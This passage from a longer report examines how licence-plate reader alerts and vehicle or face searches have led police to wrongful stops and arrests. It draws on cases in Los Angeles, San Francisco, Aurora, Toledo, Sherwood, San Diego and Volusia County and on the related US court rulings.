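A stricter rule would have drawbacks too, because witnesses often remember only part of a plate, and a search for partial matches can help an investigator who has time to go through the results. Partial matches become dangerous when officers on the road receive them as alerts that look like exact matches. Flock could label these alerts as partial, or show how many registered plates fit the entry. An officer who knew that up to 100 plates fitted would have had good reason to ask for the full number first.

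### Too many alerts to check

These checks take time, and some cities get far more alerts than their staff can check. Guessing Headlights reports that Oakland had 1.09 million alerts in 2025, including more than 620,000 for stolen vehicles or plates. Those categories alone averaged about 1,700 alerts a day, though one listed car may set off several as it crosses the city.

Even so, if comparing a photograph with an entry takes a minute, checking all 3,000 of Oakland's daily alerts would take about 50 hours of work a day, not counting calls to other agencies. Officers there left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they lacked the resources to respond.

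Switching alerts off is probably safer than sending officers to stop cars on unchecked ones. It prevents wrongful stops of innocent drivers, but it also gives up some of the recoveries that justified buying the cameras. In Los Angeles, some alerts go unanswered without any formal decision to switch them off. Officers don't have to act on an alert, and they may be dealing with another incident, unable to turn round safely, or out of the car when the alert sounds. The department's 4,575 plates with "no action taken" partly reflect how many alerts its officers can't follow up.

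A shorter list would reduce everybody's workload, and the best way to shorten it would be to remove outdated entries, because that would not reduce recoveries. However, the agencies that would have to remove them are often not the ones that receive the alerts. If a sheriff's department in California leaves a bad entry in place, the police in Minnesota and Nebraska lose hours dealing with the alerts it causes.

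### How US courts treat wrong police records

American courts have been fairly forgiving when police rely on a record that turns out to be wrong. The two main Supreme Court cases concern arrest warrants, but their reasoning can also apply to a list of stolen cars.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer still showed a warrant for Evans's arrest that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. The officer arrested Evans and found marijuana. Courts can exclude evidence that police obtain through an unlawful search, mainly to discourage police misconduct. The Supreme Court held that this rule didn't apply to a mistake by court staff, because excluding the evidence would do little to prevent such mistakes by clerks, who have no stake in the arrest.

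*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to mistakes by the police themselves. An officer in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk in neighbouring Dale County whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants. The clerk found one in the computer, but went to fetch the paper copy and learned that the warrant had been withdrawn five months before. The clerk called back within about 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun. The Court voted five to four to allow the evidence because the error was isolated negligence some way removed from the arrest.

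The clerk in *Herring* made the same kind of check as a dispatcher who calls the agency that listed a car. The check worked and would have prevented the arrest if the officers had waited 15 minutes for the answer, but the ruling gives police little reason to wait.

The *Herring* majority said the result could be different if police were reckless in maintaining their records or knowingly made false entries. In *Evans*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that police couldn't reasonably rely on a system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. A defence lawyer in Los Angeles might cite the 161 alerts as evidence of a routine problem. A prosecutor could reply that they came from thousands of plates, that the review doesn't show how many led to stops, and that a brief stop requires less justification than an arrest.

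These rulings are also of little use to a driver like Feder. They concern whether prosecutors may use evidence that police found, and a stop of an innocent driver usually produces none. The driver can still file a complaint or sue, but the officers can argue that they reasonably believed the record.

### The department's response and the Flock contract

In a response quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD attributed the 161 cases mainly to late record updates "outside of the Department's control", such as when another police agency or a car's owner took too long to clear a plate after the car was found.

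This is plausible for many of the cases, but the inspector general doesn't break down the 161 by the agency that listed the car. Some may have been the LAPD's own entries, which one of its units is responsible for removing. The department also controls what its officers do before a stop, whoever caused the delay. It could require a call to the listing agency whenever nobody is in immediate danger, as Roseville does.

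The LAPD's agreement with Flock expired on 11 July 2026, the day after the inspector general submitted the review. In *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*, Percy quotes a department spokeswoman who gave privacy, data ownership and security as the reasons. Several headlines instead linked the expiry to the false alerts in the review. Flock called the decision a "disappointing pause" based on misconceptions. Within days the two sides were renegotiating, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

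On 14 July the police commissioners approved the inspector general's recommendations. These included suspending new plate readers and new contracts until the public had been heard and the city had reassessed its vendors, and creating a standard way to record every stop that begins with an alert. If the department records these stops properly, future reviewers could determine how many drivers like the 161 were stopped, and how. The inspector general's office held an online *Public Listening Session* (2026) on 30 July.

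The suspension didn't last long. On 22 September the commissioners voted 3–0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon that includes more than 1,600 plate-reading patrol-car cameras, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026). They also approved a free three-month trial of Axon plate readers on streetlights. On 6 October the city council voted 10–4 to review the trial, which delayed it. On 27 October a motion to send the trial back to the commissioners received nine of the ten votes it needed, with six against, so the trial could go ahead, according to Rainey's *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (2026).

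Hugo Soto-Martinez, the councilman behind the motion, had asked for an independent audit of how police had used the data, oversight of sharing with outside agencies, and tighter limits on access, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). These measures would protect drivers' data, but none would remove a recovered car from a hot list or require an officer to phone the agency that listed it.

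As of early December 2026, the LAPD and Flock do not seem to have announced a new agreement. None of the 161 alerts came from the department's 138 Flock cameras; all came from Axon's in-car system, which the commissioners have voted to keep for another ten years.

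## San Francisco, Aurora, Toledo and Sherwood: drivers held at gunpoint

The Los Angeles count of high-risk stops leaves out drivers whom police held at gunpoint and then released. Their stops are documented mostly in lawsuits, police reports and body-camera footage. Four of these stops, made between 2009 and 2026, are documented well enough to show what officers knew when they drew their guns and what they could have checked first.

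### How an alert for a stolen car leads to drawn guns

In an ordinary traffic stop, an officer walks up to the window, asks for a licence and registration, and usually explains the reason for the stop. If the alert was wrong, the officer will often find out within a minute or two.

In a high-risk stop, officers typically handcuff people at gunpoint before checking whether the car is stolen. This order makes sense if the people in the car are dangerous, because an officer at the window is an easy target. But it also means officers don't look at the driver's papers or listen to the driver until the most dangerous part of the stop is over.

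Some police forces treat a stolen car as sufficient reason for this procedure. In Aurora, Colorado, the "high-risk" label applied automatically to any car officers believed was stolen, according to Reason's *The Cops Who Drew Guns and Forced an Innocent Family To Lie*. John Tollakson, an Aurora lieutenant, wrote that people in stolen cars are fairly often armed and that the suspects fairly often include teenagers, but he gave no figures. Any figures would apply only to cars that really are stolen. Where most alerts are misreads, as in Roseville, an officer who makes a high-risk stop on an unchecked alert will probably point a gun at someone who has done nothing.

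An innocent driver doesn't know about the alert. The driver may argue, reach for a phone or walk the wrong way, and officers who expect a car thief may take any of these as a threat.

### San Francisco, 2009: nobody read the whole plate

At about 11:15 pm on 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, was driving a burgundy Lexus along Mission Street in San Francisco. Judge William Sessions described what happened next in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco, et al* (2014).

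A plate reader on a passing patrol car misread Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza hadn't seen the plate directly. Esparza and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert for another officer to act on. He also asked a dispatcher to look up 5SOW750. The dispatcher confirmed that police wanted that plate, which belonged to a grey GMC truck. Because the lookup used the computer's reading, it couldn't show whether Green's Lexus had that plate.

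Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and saw the Lexus go by. He noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched and radioed Esparza for a description of the car. Esparza said it was a dark burgundy Lexus, but didn't say whether he had read the plate. Kim decided on a high-risk stop and followed Green while waiting for backup, at one point stopping right behind the Lexus at a red light. Nothing blocked his view of the plate. Reading the other four characters would have taken a few seconds, and Kim later admitted that if he had read them, he would have had no reasonable suspicion to stop the car.

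Kim had assumed that Esparza had read the plate. San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate and confirm that it was wanted, but had no policy on which officer should do this when one received the alert and another made the stop.

Once backup arrived, Kim pulled Green over. At least four officers pointed guns, one of them a shotgun, and gave conflicting orders. Kim had Green kneel, which was difficult because of her bad knees, and handcuffed her. The officers searched Green and the car and found nothing. Kim ran the full plate only after the search, and it belonged to a burgundy Lexus that nobody had reported stolen. Green says the handcuffs stayed on for at least ten minutes and the stop lasted 18 to 20, while the city says it was much shorter. Green, a driver for the city's transit system, needed counselling and missed several weeks of work, according to ABA Journal's *City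 faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*.

### Aurora, 2020: the right number, but a different vehicle

On the morning of 2 August 2020, Brittney Gilliam was sitting in a parked blue Dodge with four girls: her 6-year-old daughter, her 17-year-old sister and two nieces aged 12 and 14. They had driven to a nail salon and found it closed, and Gilliam was looking for another on her phone.

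A plate reader at a nearby junction had flagged the Dodge as stolen. Officer Darian Dasko, who was on patrol with a trainee, Madisen Moen, recognised the alert because the same car had triggered it several times in July. Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021) contains reports by 13 officers, including Dasko and Moen. Dasko describes checking the alert's photograph, which showed a blue Dodge, and Moen describes confirming the plate, CNK737, on the parked car.

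Both matched, but the photograph in an alert shows the car that has just passed the camera. Comparing it with a parked car can confirm that officers have found the car that set off the alert, but not that it is the stolen car.

Dasko's body camera started recording at 10:54. When Gilliam asked the reason for the stop, Dasko said the car was stolen. Gilliam replied that it belonged to her sister and had been stolen "a long time ago", and offered to show the registration. By 10:58, the call log recorded three people at gunpoint. The officers ordered Gilliam and the girls to lie face down and handcuffed Gilliam, the 17-year-old and the 12-year-old.

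Officer Michael Enriquez found the mistake while driving to the scene. He searched the police databases for the plate and found both the blue Dodge, with its registered owner, and a yellow Honda motorcycle with Montana plates, listed as stolen since April. Enriquez didn't record how long the search took, but it was quick enough to do on the way to a call. The Dodge was already parked, so Dasko could have run the same search before approaching it.

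Dasko had relied on a dispatcher instead. Sergeant David Wells heard the two officers ask over the radio whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, and the dispatcher answered "the vehicle". Wells places this around the start of the stop, while Dasko's report mentions a confirmation only after Gilliam was on the ground. The dispatcher's answer was correct, because a motorcycle had been stolen, but nobody had asked what kind of vehicle it was.

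The children spent about 10 minutes on the ground according to Reason, or about 15 according to Denverite's *When Aurora police held four children on the ground at gunpoint* (2021). Reason found from the video that Dasko took another six minutes to remove Gilliam's handcuffs after learning that the car wasn't stolen.

Accounts of the Aurora error differ. Dasko and Moen called it a misread, and the Institute for Justice lists it as one. Tollakson suspected an outdated entry, because thieves had taken the Dodge in February 2020 and police had recovered it three days later. But Enriquez's search showed no current theft record for the Dodge, only one for a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. The camera had read the number correctly, and the system had matched it to the wrong vehicle. Aurora's police chief, Vanessa Wilson, explained afterwards that the plate readers searched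 by number alone, not by state or by make and model, according to Sentinel Colorado's *No charges for Aurora cops who drew guns on handcuffed Black girls*.

The difference matters because looking up the record would have helped, while a sharper camera wouldn't have. Police could have checked the record after any of the July alerts. Instead, the repeated alerts seem to have made Dasko more confident that this was a stolen car that kept getting away.

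Prosecutors charged nobody. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer who reviewed the stop for them, concluded that the officers had followed their training. He recommended changing the tactics officers are taught. Wilson apologised to the family and offered to pay for the children's therapy. In January 2021, a police spokesperson told Sentinel Colorado that the high-risk stop policies hadn't specifically changed, but later that month the city told Denverite that it had adjusted its training to give officers more discretion. Aurora settled the family's lawsuit for $1.9 million in February 2024, according to a summary of NBC News' *Black Family Including 6-Year-Old Held at Gunpoint Over ALPR Error* (2024).

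### Toledo, 2024: a stop that continued after the plate didn't match

At about 4:30 pm on 11 April 2024, Officer Adrian Wilson of the Toledo police in Ohio found a red Dodge pickup truck that had set off a Flock alert. The driver, Brandon Upchurch, had just picked up his cousin from work. The camera had misread a 7 on the truck's plate as a 2, and the resulting number matched the plate of a stolen Chevrolet Malibu.

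Toledo's rules required officers to compare the plate on the vehicle with the one in the alert, according to Upchurch's legal complaint, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025). As in San Francisco, the comparison would have taken a few seconds. Wilson could also have noticed the mismatch between a pickup truck and a Malibu. The mismatch didn't rule out a crime, since thieves put stolen plates on other cars, but it was a good reason to read the plate again.

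The complaint and the police report differ on when Wilson learned of the mistake. According to the complaint, Wilson pointed a gun at Upchurch from behind the patrol car's door, ordered him to throw out his keys, and then read the truck's real plate to a dispatcher while asking for backup. Upchurch's lawyers believe the dispatcher replied that the truck wasn't stolen. They say that Wilson continued because, based on Upchurch's behavior, "he believed that there was something more to the situation", and that he didn't tell the other officers the plate was different.

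According to WTOL's account of the police report, officers noticed only after the arrest that the plate was "misshapen and angled down" and that the plate reader had misread it. The report also says Upchurch repeatedly refused to get out, then walked away. Wilson reportedly feared that Upchurch would run and might have a weapon, and released a police dog, which bit Upchurch's right arm and pulled him down. According to Atlanta Black Star, Upchurch was walking towards the grass and about to kneel as ordered when Wilson released the dog.

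If the complaint is right, the check happened in time and Wilson disregarded the result. Upchurch's behaviour made Wilson suspicious, but Upchurch was reacting to the stop. He kept asking why police had pulled him over, and no officer had given a reason. An officer who has stopped somebody by mistake can easily take confusion or anger as evidence that the stop was justified.

Upchurch went to hospital and then spent several hours in jail, charged with resisting arrest and obstructing official business. Wilson added a third charge three months later, and all three were dismissed in August 2024. By then, Toledo Police's public briefing, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024), had confirmed that neither the truck nor its plate was stolen.

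An internal investigation cleared the use of the dog, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*. Wilson received a verbal reprimand for failing to verify the plate, which the department attributed to "lack of energy, inattention, or carelessness". Upchurch sued for at least $75,000 and settled for $35,000, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

Green, Gilliam and Upchurch are all Black, and Gilliam told The Denver Post that the stop would never have happened to a white family. Three cases can't show whether police are more likely to make a high-risk stop on a false alert when the driver is Black. To find out, police would have to record the driver's race and the type of stop for every alert they act on.

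### Sherwood, 2026: a dispatcher's answer that came too late

On 11 February 2026, Officer Seth Kinkade stopped an SUV near a pair of Flock cameras in Sherwood, Arkansas. Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* describes the stop. Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. A second officer, Joe Lackey, arrived and ordered the driver's partner out at gunpoint, and officers handcuffed her too. The couple's six-week-old baby was left alone in a car seat in the back, according to the Institute for Justice.

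As the officers walked to the back of the SUV, a dispatcher radioed "52", the local code for a plate with no theft report. Kinkade asked, "Are you sure?" He then looked at the plate again and explained the mistake to the driver. The SUV's plate was APX 55X, and the stolen one was APX 55Y.

The dispatcher had evidently searched for the plate on the SUV, since 55Y would have come back as stolen. This was a better check than the one in San Francisco, where the dispatcher looked up the misread number, but it came a few minutes too late. Kinkade could also have taken a second or two to compare the last letter with the alert. There is no explanation in the record for why he didn't, and Carscoops asked the department but reported no answer. Because the cameras aren't "completely perfect", as one officer told the couple, police have reason to check the plate before drawing a gun.

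In 2018, deputies held the privacy campaigner Brian Hofer at gunpoint over a rental car that had been reported stolen and then recovered. An entry in the Institute for Justice's list that matches the stop places it in Hercules, California, in November of that year. A Vigilant plate reader flagged the car, and officers held the driver's brother at gunpoint too. Reading the plate themselves would not have shown officers the error, because the plate was correct and the database still listed the car as stolen. They would have had to contact the agency that listed it or the rental company, which could take several minutes or longer. That delay would have been a better reason for an ordinary stop than for a high-risk one, because the driver could have shown the rental agreement.

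### Does an unverified alert justify a stop?

Green sued San Francisco, its police department and Kim. A federal judge threw out the case before trial, finding that Kim had made a "good faith, reasonable mistake". In 2014, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reversed that decision and sent the case back for a jury trial.

The city didn't dispute that an unconfirmed alert isn't enough on its own for reasonable suspicion. It argued that Kim could rely on Esparza because Esparza, as the officer in the camera car, was responsible for checking the alert and had never indicated that he hadn't read the plate. Police have to rely on each other, and the court accepted that they may. If Esparza had misread the plate himself and told Kim that it matched, Kim could reasonably have believed him.

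But Esparza had not mentioned reading the plate, and the judges would not treat that silence as confirmation. No policy made the check Esparza's job alone. Kim had also heard that the plate belonged to a grey truck, and had time to read the Lexus's plate at the red light. The city replied that the mismatch made the Lexus more suspicious, because thieves use stolen plates to hide other crimes. This is a fair point, but a misread produces the same mismatch, and reading the plate would show which had happened. The court concluded that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

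The judges then considered the guns and handcuffs separately. They wrote that even when police have reasonable suspicion, using such methods ordinarily turns a brief stop into an arrest, which requires probable cause. They had allowed exceptions when a suspect was uncooperative or likely to flee, when police had information that the suspect was armed, or when a violent crime had just happened or was about to. None of these exceptions applied to Green.

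The city argued that suspicion of car theft was enough to justify the force. The court cited an earlier case in which police had acted unlawfully by drawing guns on two cooperative men, even though the officers were looking for suspects in 19 armed robberies. A jury could therefore find that the officers had used excessive force on Green, who was alone, outnumbered and doing as they asked. A San Francisco sergeant testified that police learn that "the weapon should only cover what you're willing to destroy", and the officers could have kept their guns pointed at the ground.

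The court also refused, at that stage, to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violate a clearly established right. But it didn't decide that Kim had broken the law, and it left a jury to decide whether Kim's reliance on Esparza was reasonable. The city had already conceded that an unconfirmed alert doesn't justify a stop. The digital rights group EFF therefore slightly overstated the decision when it presented the ruling as notice to police that an alert without human verification isn't enough to pull someone over.

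The ruling also binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, which does not include Aurora, Toledo or Sherwood. *Green* is compatible with the Supreme Court's later decision in *Kansas v. Glover*, where the officer had checked that the truck matched the record. The Brennan Center cautiously reads *Green* as a sign that an alert may sometimes not be enough to justify a stop.

The part of *Green* about verification might not have helped Gilliam much in the Aurora case. Moen had read the plate, and by Wells's account a dispatcher had confirmed a stolen vehicle, so the officers could argue that they had done both checks. Gilliam would have had a stronger argument about the guns and handcuffs, because the mere suspicion that a car is stolen doesn't show that the people in it are dangerous.

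### How often does this happen?

The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records for cases in which police had stopped, detained or arrested innocent people because of errors involving plate readers. In July 2026 it published an analysis of 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed guns at somebody before realising their mistake.

Machine errors accounted for about one-third of the mistakes. In the rest, officers had entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system told them. This doesn't fit the article's headline, which blames "AI License Plate Camera Errors". Some of the classification is also debatable, since the institute describes Aurora as a misread. If Aurora was among the nine or so machine errors, it should be counted separately, because the software worked as designed but wasn't designed to take the plate's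 state into account.

The institute's list had grown to 37 entries by the autumn. One entry is Roseville, where the police report no wrongful stops, and others are arrests that investigators made after searching stored camera images, without an alert, so the total isn't a count of stops. The two-thirds figure comes from the original 27 entries and may not hold for the longer list. Seventeen of the 37 short descriptions mention guns, though some of the others may leave them out.

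The institute has a stake in the subject because it represents residents who are suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their cameras. Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), filed against Norfolk, calls the city's 172 cameras a "dragnet surveillance program". A court has since upheld Norfolk's programme, and the residents said in January 2026 that they would appeal. The institute's wider list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), covers 197 incidents, including officers stalking former partners, and links each one to its original source.

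The count is almost certainly too low. It excludes plate readers mounted on vehicles, so a stop like Green's wouldn't be counted today. There is also no national record of plate-reader errors, so the count is skewed towards stops that drew attention. Bystanders filmed the Aurora stop, for example, and Upchurch needed hospital treatment.

The institute doesn't calculate a rate, and nobody else could from these cases, because that requires knowing how many stops police make because of alerts and how many of the drivers turn out to be innocent. Dividing 27 by the billions of plates that cameras read would be meaningless, since almost none of those reads lead to a stop. Comparing 27 with the number of stolen cars recovered would be no better, since police have a reason to record every recovery and much less reason to record a mistake.

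Even a department searching its own files can miss these stops. Aurora uses internal codes so that staff can search for incidents in which officers pointed a gun at someone or used handcuffs. Nobody had entered either code for the Gilliam stop. Tollakson added them the next day.

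## San Diego: an arrest based on a car's appearance

Witnesses to a crime often remember the car but not its plate. Plate readers can still help, because they store a picture of each passing car along with the text of its plate. In San Jose's network, software also identifies features such as the make, according to the Institute for Justice. An officer can then search for, say, every red Alfa Romeo that passed a camera on the afternoon of the crime. Flock calls this technology "vehicle signature".

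The word "signature" is misleading because it implies that the description identifies a single car. Many cars share the same make, model and colour, so the software can return the wrong car even if it describes every car correctly. A dent, sticker or roof rack narrows the search only if the witness noticed it and the picture shows it.

These searches can still be useful because each result includes a plate, which usually leads to an owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) lists identifying potential suspects among the ordinary police uses of plate readers. Fortune (2026) reports Flock's own claim that its cameras helped close about a million investigations in a year, but that figure covers all uses of the cameras.

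### How many cars fit a description?

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real search. Flock advertises 20 billion reads a month, which is roughly 230 reads per camera per hour across its approximately 120,000 cameras. Landes reports in *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* that San Diego has about 500 cameras, which would make about 115,000 reads an hour at that rate. The share of traffic that fits each description and the three cameras each car passes in the hour are assumptions.

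| Description | Assumed share of traffic | Matching reads per hour | Different cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common SUV, any colour | 1 in 200 | 575 | 192 |
| The same SUV in black | 1 in 1,000 | 115 | 38 |
| Rare sports car in one colour | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A detective whose search returns 38 black SUVs knows that at least 37 of them are unrelated to the crime. A search for a rare car is more misleading, because a single result looks like the culprit's car. If such cars pass at random, at an average of 0.38 an hour, the chance that at least one unrelated car shows up in a given hour is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about one in three. The culprit's car may not show up at all, since 500 cameras cover only some of a city's roads.

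### The arrest of Hugo Parra

On the afternoon of 26 November 2025, San Diego police received a call about an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. Marx and Hargrove (2026) used police reports and legal claims against the city to reconstruct what followed in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, published by the Times of San Diego.

About ten minutes after the call, officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo. The driver fled on the wrong side of the road, then onto the freeway at up to 100 miles an hour, and officers lost the car near Little Italy. They never got a clear look at the plate.

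Twenty-three seconds after the attempted stop, a Flock camera five miles away in Old Town photographed a red Alfa Romeo. Its owner, Ariel Beltran, was driving to a cigar lounge with his friend Hugo Parra and another man. Detective Gary Gonzales, who had taken part in the chase, received the photograph and wrote that he "recognized the vehicle" by its red paint and black tinted windows.

An officer in Old Town watched the three men get out of the car. The victim had described a Hispanic man in his 20s with a goatee and a grey hoodie. The officer radioed that one of the three, a heavy-set Hispanic man, matched the description except for his white hoodie. Police arrested all three and brought the victim to Old Town, where he said he recognised Parra by "the jacket and the beard" and his skin colour. Officers searched the car and found no weapon.

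They took Parra and Beltran to jail anyway. Beltran posted bail the next day, but Parra couldn't afford it. The Times of San Diego reports that Parra spent nearly a month in jail on charges of assault with a firearm and evading police. 10News reports that, according to the men's lawsuit, he was held until mid-December, which would be closer to three weeks. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

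### What the timestamp ruled out

Beltran's car would have had to cover five miles in 23 seconds, at about 780 miles an hour, to be the one that officers had tried to stop. A small difference between the camera's clock and the police clock can't explain this. The trip takes three minutes even at 100 miles an hour, so the clocks would have had to differ by more than two and a half minutes. The officers were also presumably still behind the other Alfa Romeo when the camera photographed Beltran's.

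Some accounts overstate what the timestamp proves. The Institute for Justice places Beltran's car five miles away when the crime occurred, but the photograph dates from about ten minutes after the call, and a car can easily drive five miles in that time. On its own, the timestamp shows only that Beltran's car wasn't the one police chased. That was enough to undo the match, though, because Gonzales had picked out the car as the one from the chase. Without that link, police had a car of the right make and colour and nothing to connect it to Golden Hill. (Landes writes that the camera photographed the car 23 seconds after police *lost* the suspect. This would make the timestamp weaker evidence, since the chase ended closer to Old Town, but it conflicts with the fuller account in the Times of San Diego.)

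It isn't clear why nobody did this calculation. The suspect had last been heading north on Interstate 5, roughly towards Old Town, so the location of the red Alfa Romeo probably seemed to fit. Gonzales may have looked at the picture and not at the exact time. With an armed suspect at large, officers could perhaps defend stopping the three men to ask questions. But comparing the two times before jailing anybody would have taken only a minute.

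They also had weeks to do it afterwards. Beltran phoned and emailed the detective for several days, and went to the police station to try to clear his name. He told the Times of San Diego that the detective seemed to be around but "just didn't care to talk to me".

Officers had Beltran's plate by then, and a plate search is much more precise than a search for red Alfa Romeos. According to the lawsuit, a plate search would have shown Beltran driving straight from an apartment complex to the cigar lounge. The men said in their earlier claims that their route passed several other Flock cameras and that location data from their phones could have supported their account. The apartment complex had security cameras too.

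An arrested person can't search the police's camera records, and police keep them for only a limited time. In San Jose, officers can look up a car's movements over the past 30 days. If San Diego keeps its records for about as long, those showing Beltran's route may have been close to deletion when Parra got out. A defence lawyer would have to know about the records and ask for them quickly.

Some drivers have been luckier and had evidence of their own. In August 2026, police in Reidsville, North Carolina, cited a Flock picture when they accused Amadeus Purcell of reckless driving. According to the Institute for Justice, Purcell had a Wendy's receipt in the car showing that he had been somewhere else.

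### The city's answer

San Diego hasn't publicly explained the arrests. Parra and Beltran each filed a claim for $1.5 million in April 2026, and the city denied both. The police and the city attorney's office declined to comment to the Times of San Diego.

The two men sued in federal court on 23 June. The City of San Diego's *Litigation Log* (2026) lists the city and nine officers, including Gonzales, as defendants in a case alleging false arrest and civil rights violations. The men also accuse the police of negligence and of failing to investigate further. No ruling seems to have been reported as of early December 2026. Refugee and civil liberties advocates sued separately to shut down the whole camera network, according to Voice of San Diego's *Activists Sue City to Block Flock* (2026).

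### Volusia County, Florida: the wrong Durango

In San Diego, the description was correct but fitted more than one car. In Florida, the description itself was wrong.

On the night of 4 October 2025, a speeding SUV hit a car and a motorcycle on Interstate 4 in Volusia County and drove on. Three people died. A witness told troopers that the SUV was a black Dodge Durango. Troopers searched Flock's records for that description and found a black Durango belonging to Lindsey Isaacs, 23. The search warrant affidavit is attached to the State of Florida's *State's Motion to Intervene and Response to Petition for Writ of Replevin* (2026), in which prosecutors opposed returning the car. According to the affidavit, a camera three miles before the crash site recorded Isaacs's car at 9:51 pm, and the crash happened at about 9:53.

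This time the timestamp didn't clear the driver. Driving three miles in two minutes requires an average speed of 90 miles an hour, and a witness had estimated the Durango's speed at 100 to 115, according to FlaglerLive. Because both times were given only to the minute, the real gap could have been from one to three minutes, and the average speed from 60 to 180 miles an hour.

Isaacs's defenders drew opposite conclusions from these times. In FOX 35 Orlando's *New suspect charged after wrongful arrest in deadly Flagler County crash*, defence lawyer Patrick McGeehan said that Isaacs was "well past" the site when the crash happened, while Jennifer Coffindaffer, a former FBI agent, said that the car couldn't have got there in time. The published times are too imprecise to support either claim.

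Troopers had another reason to suspect Isaacs. FlaglerLive reports that she said she hadn't gone anywhere after 6:30 that evening and that somebody must have stolen the car, but video from a shop showed her getting out of it at 8:08. The video was good evidence of who was driving the car, but it couldn't show that the car had been in the crash. In their motion, prosecutors described the video and then simply asserted that "the same Dodge Durango was involved in this crash".

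Better evidence already existed. A 911 caller that night had reported a maroon Durango with a plate beginning 458, according to a partial transcript obtained by ClickOrlando (2026). Isaacs's plate did not begin with those digits. WFTV reports that the paint left on the other vehicles was red. Another witness had the full plate number of the maroon car, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*. The station found no mention of this witness or the 911 call in Isaacs's arrest report.

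The Highway Patrol towed Isaacs's car within hours of the crash. Almost six months later, on 31 March 2026, prosecutors were still arguing that it "would likely contain" evidence such as impact damage and transferred paint. Investigators could have inspected the car in the evidence lot. They also had a warrant covering its event data recorder, which stores speed and other data from around a collision, but Isaacs's later lawsuit alleges that they never downloaded the data.

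Troopers arrested Isaacs in mid-April on eight felony charges with a combined maximum of 145 years in prison, as FlaglerLive reported at the time. She spent 13 days in jail. McGeehan pointed out that the car had no damage. Prosecutors had become worried about the case and asked the Highway Patrol's leadership for help. A specialist team took over, interviewed more witnesses and listened to the 911 call.

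The team then used the regional camera network to track a maroon Durango to a body shop, whose owner had pictures of the damage. The car's computer had recorded a speed of 112 mph seconds before a possible crash. Prosecutors dropped the case against Isaacs on 22 May and charged the maroon car's driver.

Cameras helped investigators find both the wrong car and the one they now believe is right. The second search started from better information, including part of a plate. The team's leader said a maroon car could easily look black in the dark. If the troopers' first search covered only black Durangos, it couldn't have returned the maroon one, and every car they found was the wrong one.

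Isaacs has sued the Highway Patrol and the troopers, alleging that they lied under oath about marks on the car. The agency had said earlier that it was reviewing the case, but it didn't respond to questions about the lawsuit (FOX 13, *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*, 2026). In September 2026 Isaacs testified to Congress about the arrest (Charles, *Florida Woman Tells Congress She Spent 13 Days In Jail*, 2026).

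### Why more time didn't help

An officer who receives an alert may have only a minute or two before the car is out of sight. In an appearance search, an investigator chooses the description, area and hours to search, and can usually examine the results before acting. The San Diego search took place during a manhunt, but police had weeks to correct the mistake. The Florida troopers had six months before they arrested anybody.

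That time is useful only if investigators look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Coffindaffer suggested that the Florida troopers had fallen into confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. They took "smudge or rub marks" on Isaacs's car for traces of a crash, and their arrest affidavit even cited her remark that she was a good driver. In San Diego, the white hoodie and the missing gun should have counted against the match, but police still made the arrest.

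The software found a red Alfa Romeo and a black Durango, as asked, and the investigators concluded that each was the car they were looking for. This differs from automation bias, in which people accept a wrong answer from software. The Institute for Justice therefore counts the San Diego case as a human error.

Evidence gathered after a match can also seem more independent than it is. The victim saw Parra only because the search had led police to him. The red paint, the 911 call and the time of the chase were better evidence because they came before police had a suspect, so the match couldn't have influenced them.

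Search software could do part of this check. If an officer enters the time and place where police last saw the suspect's car, the software could hide or flag pictures from any camera the car couldn't have reached in time. Even at 120 miles an hour, a car needs two and a half minutes to travel five miles, so the software would have flagged the picture of Beltran's car.

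## Detroit: how a face search led to wrongful arrests

The searches in San Diego and Volusia County returned cars, and police then had to find out who had been driving. A face search returns a person's name, but the only evidence behind the name is that two pictures look alike. Detroit police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan knows of three people, all Black, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face search.

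Robert Williams's case was the first of these to become public. He sued the city, and much of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives his side. But the police chief at the time, James Craig, publicly conceded several of its main points.

### From a shop video to a name

On 2 October 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was there for two minutes and talked face to face with a salesperson for about 25 seconds. The security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, mostly from behind, and the cap shaded his face.

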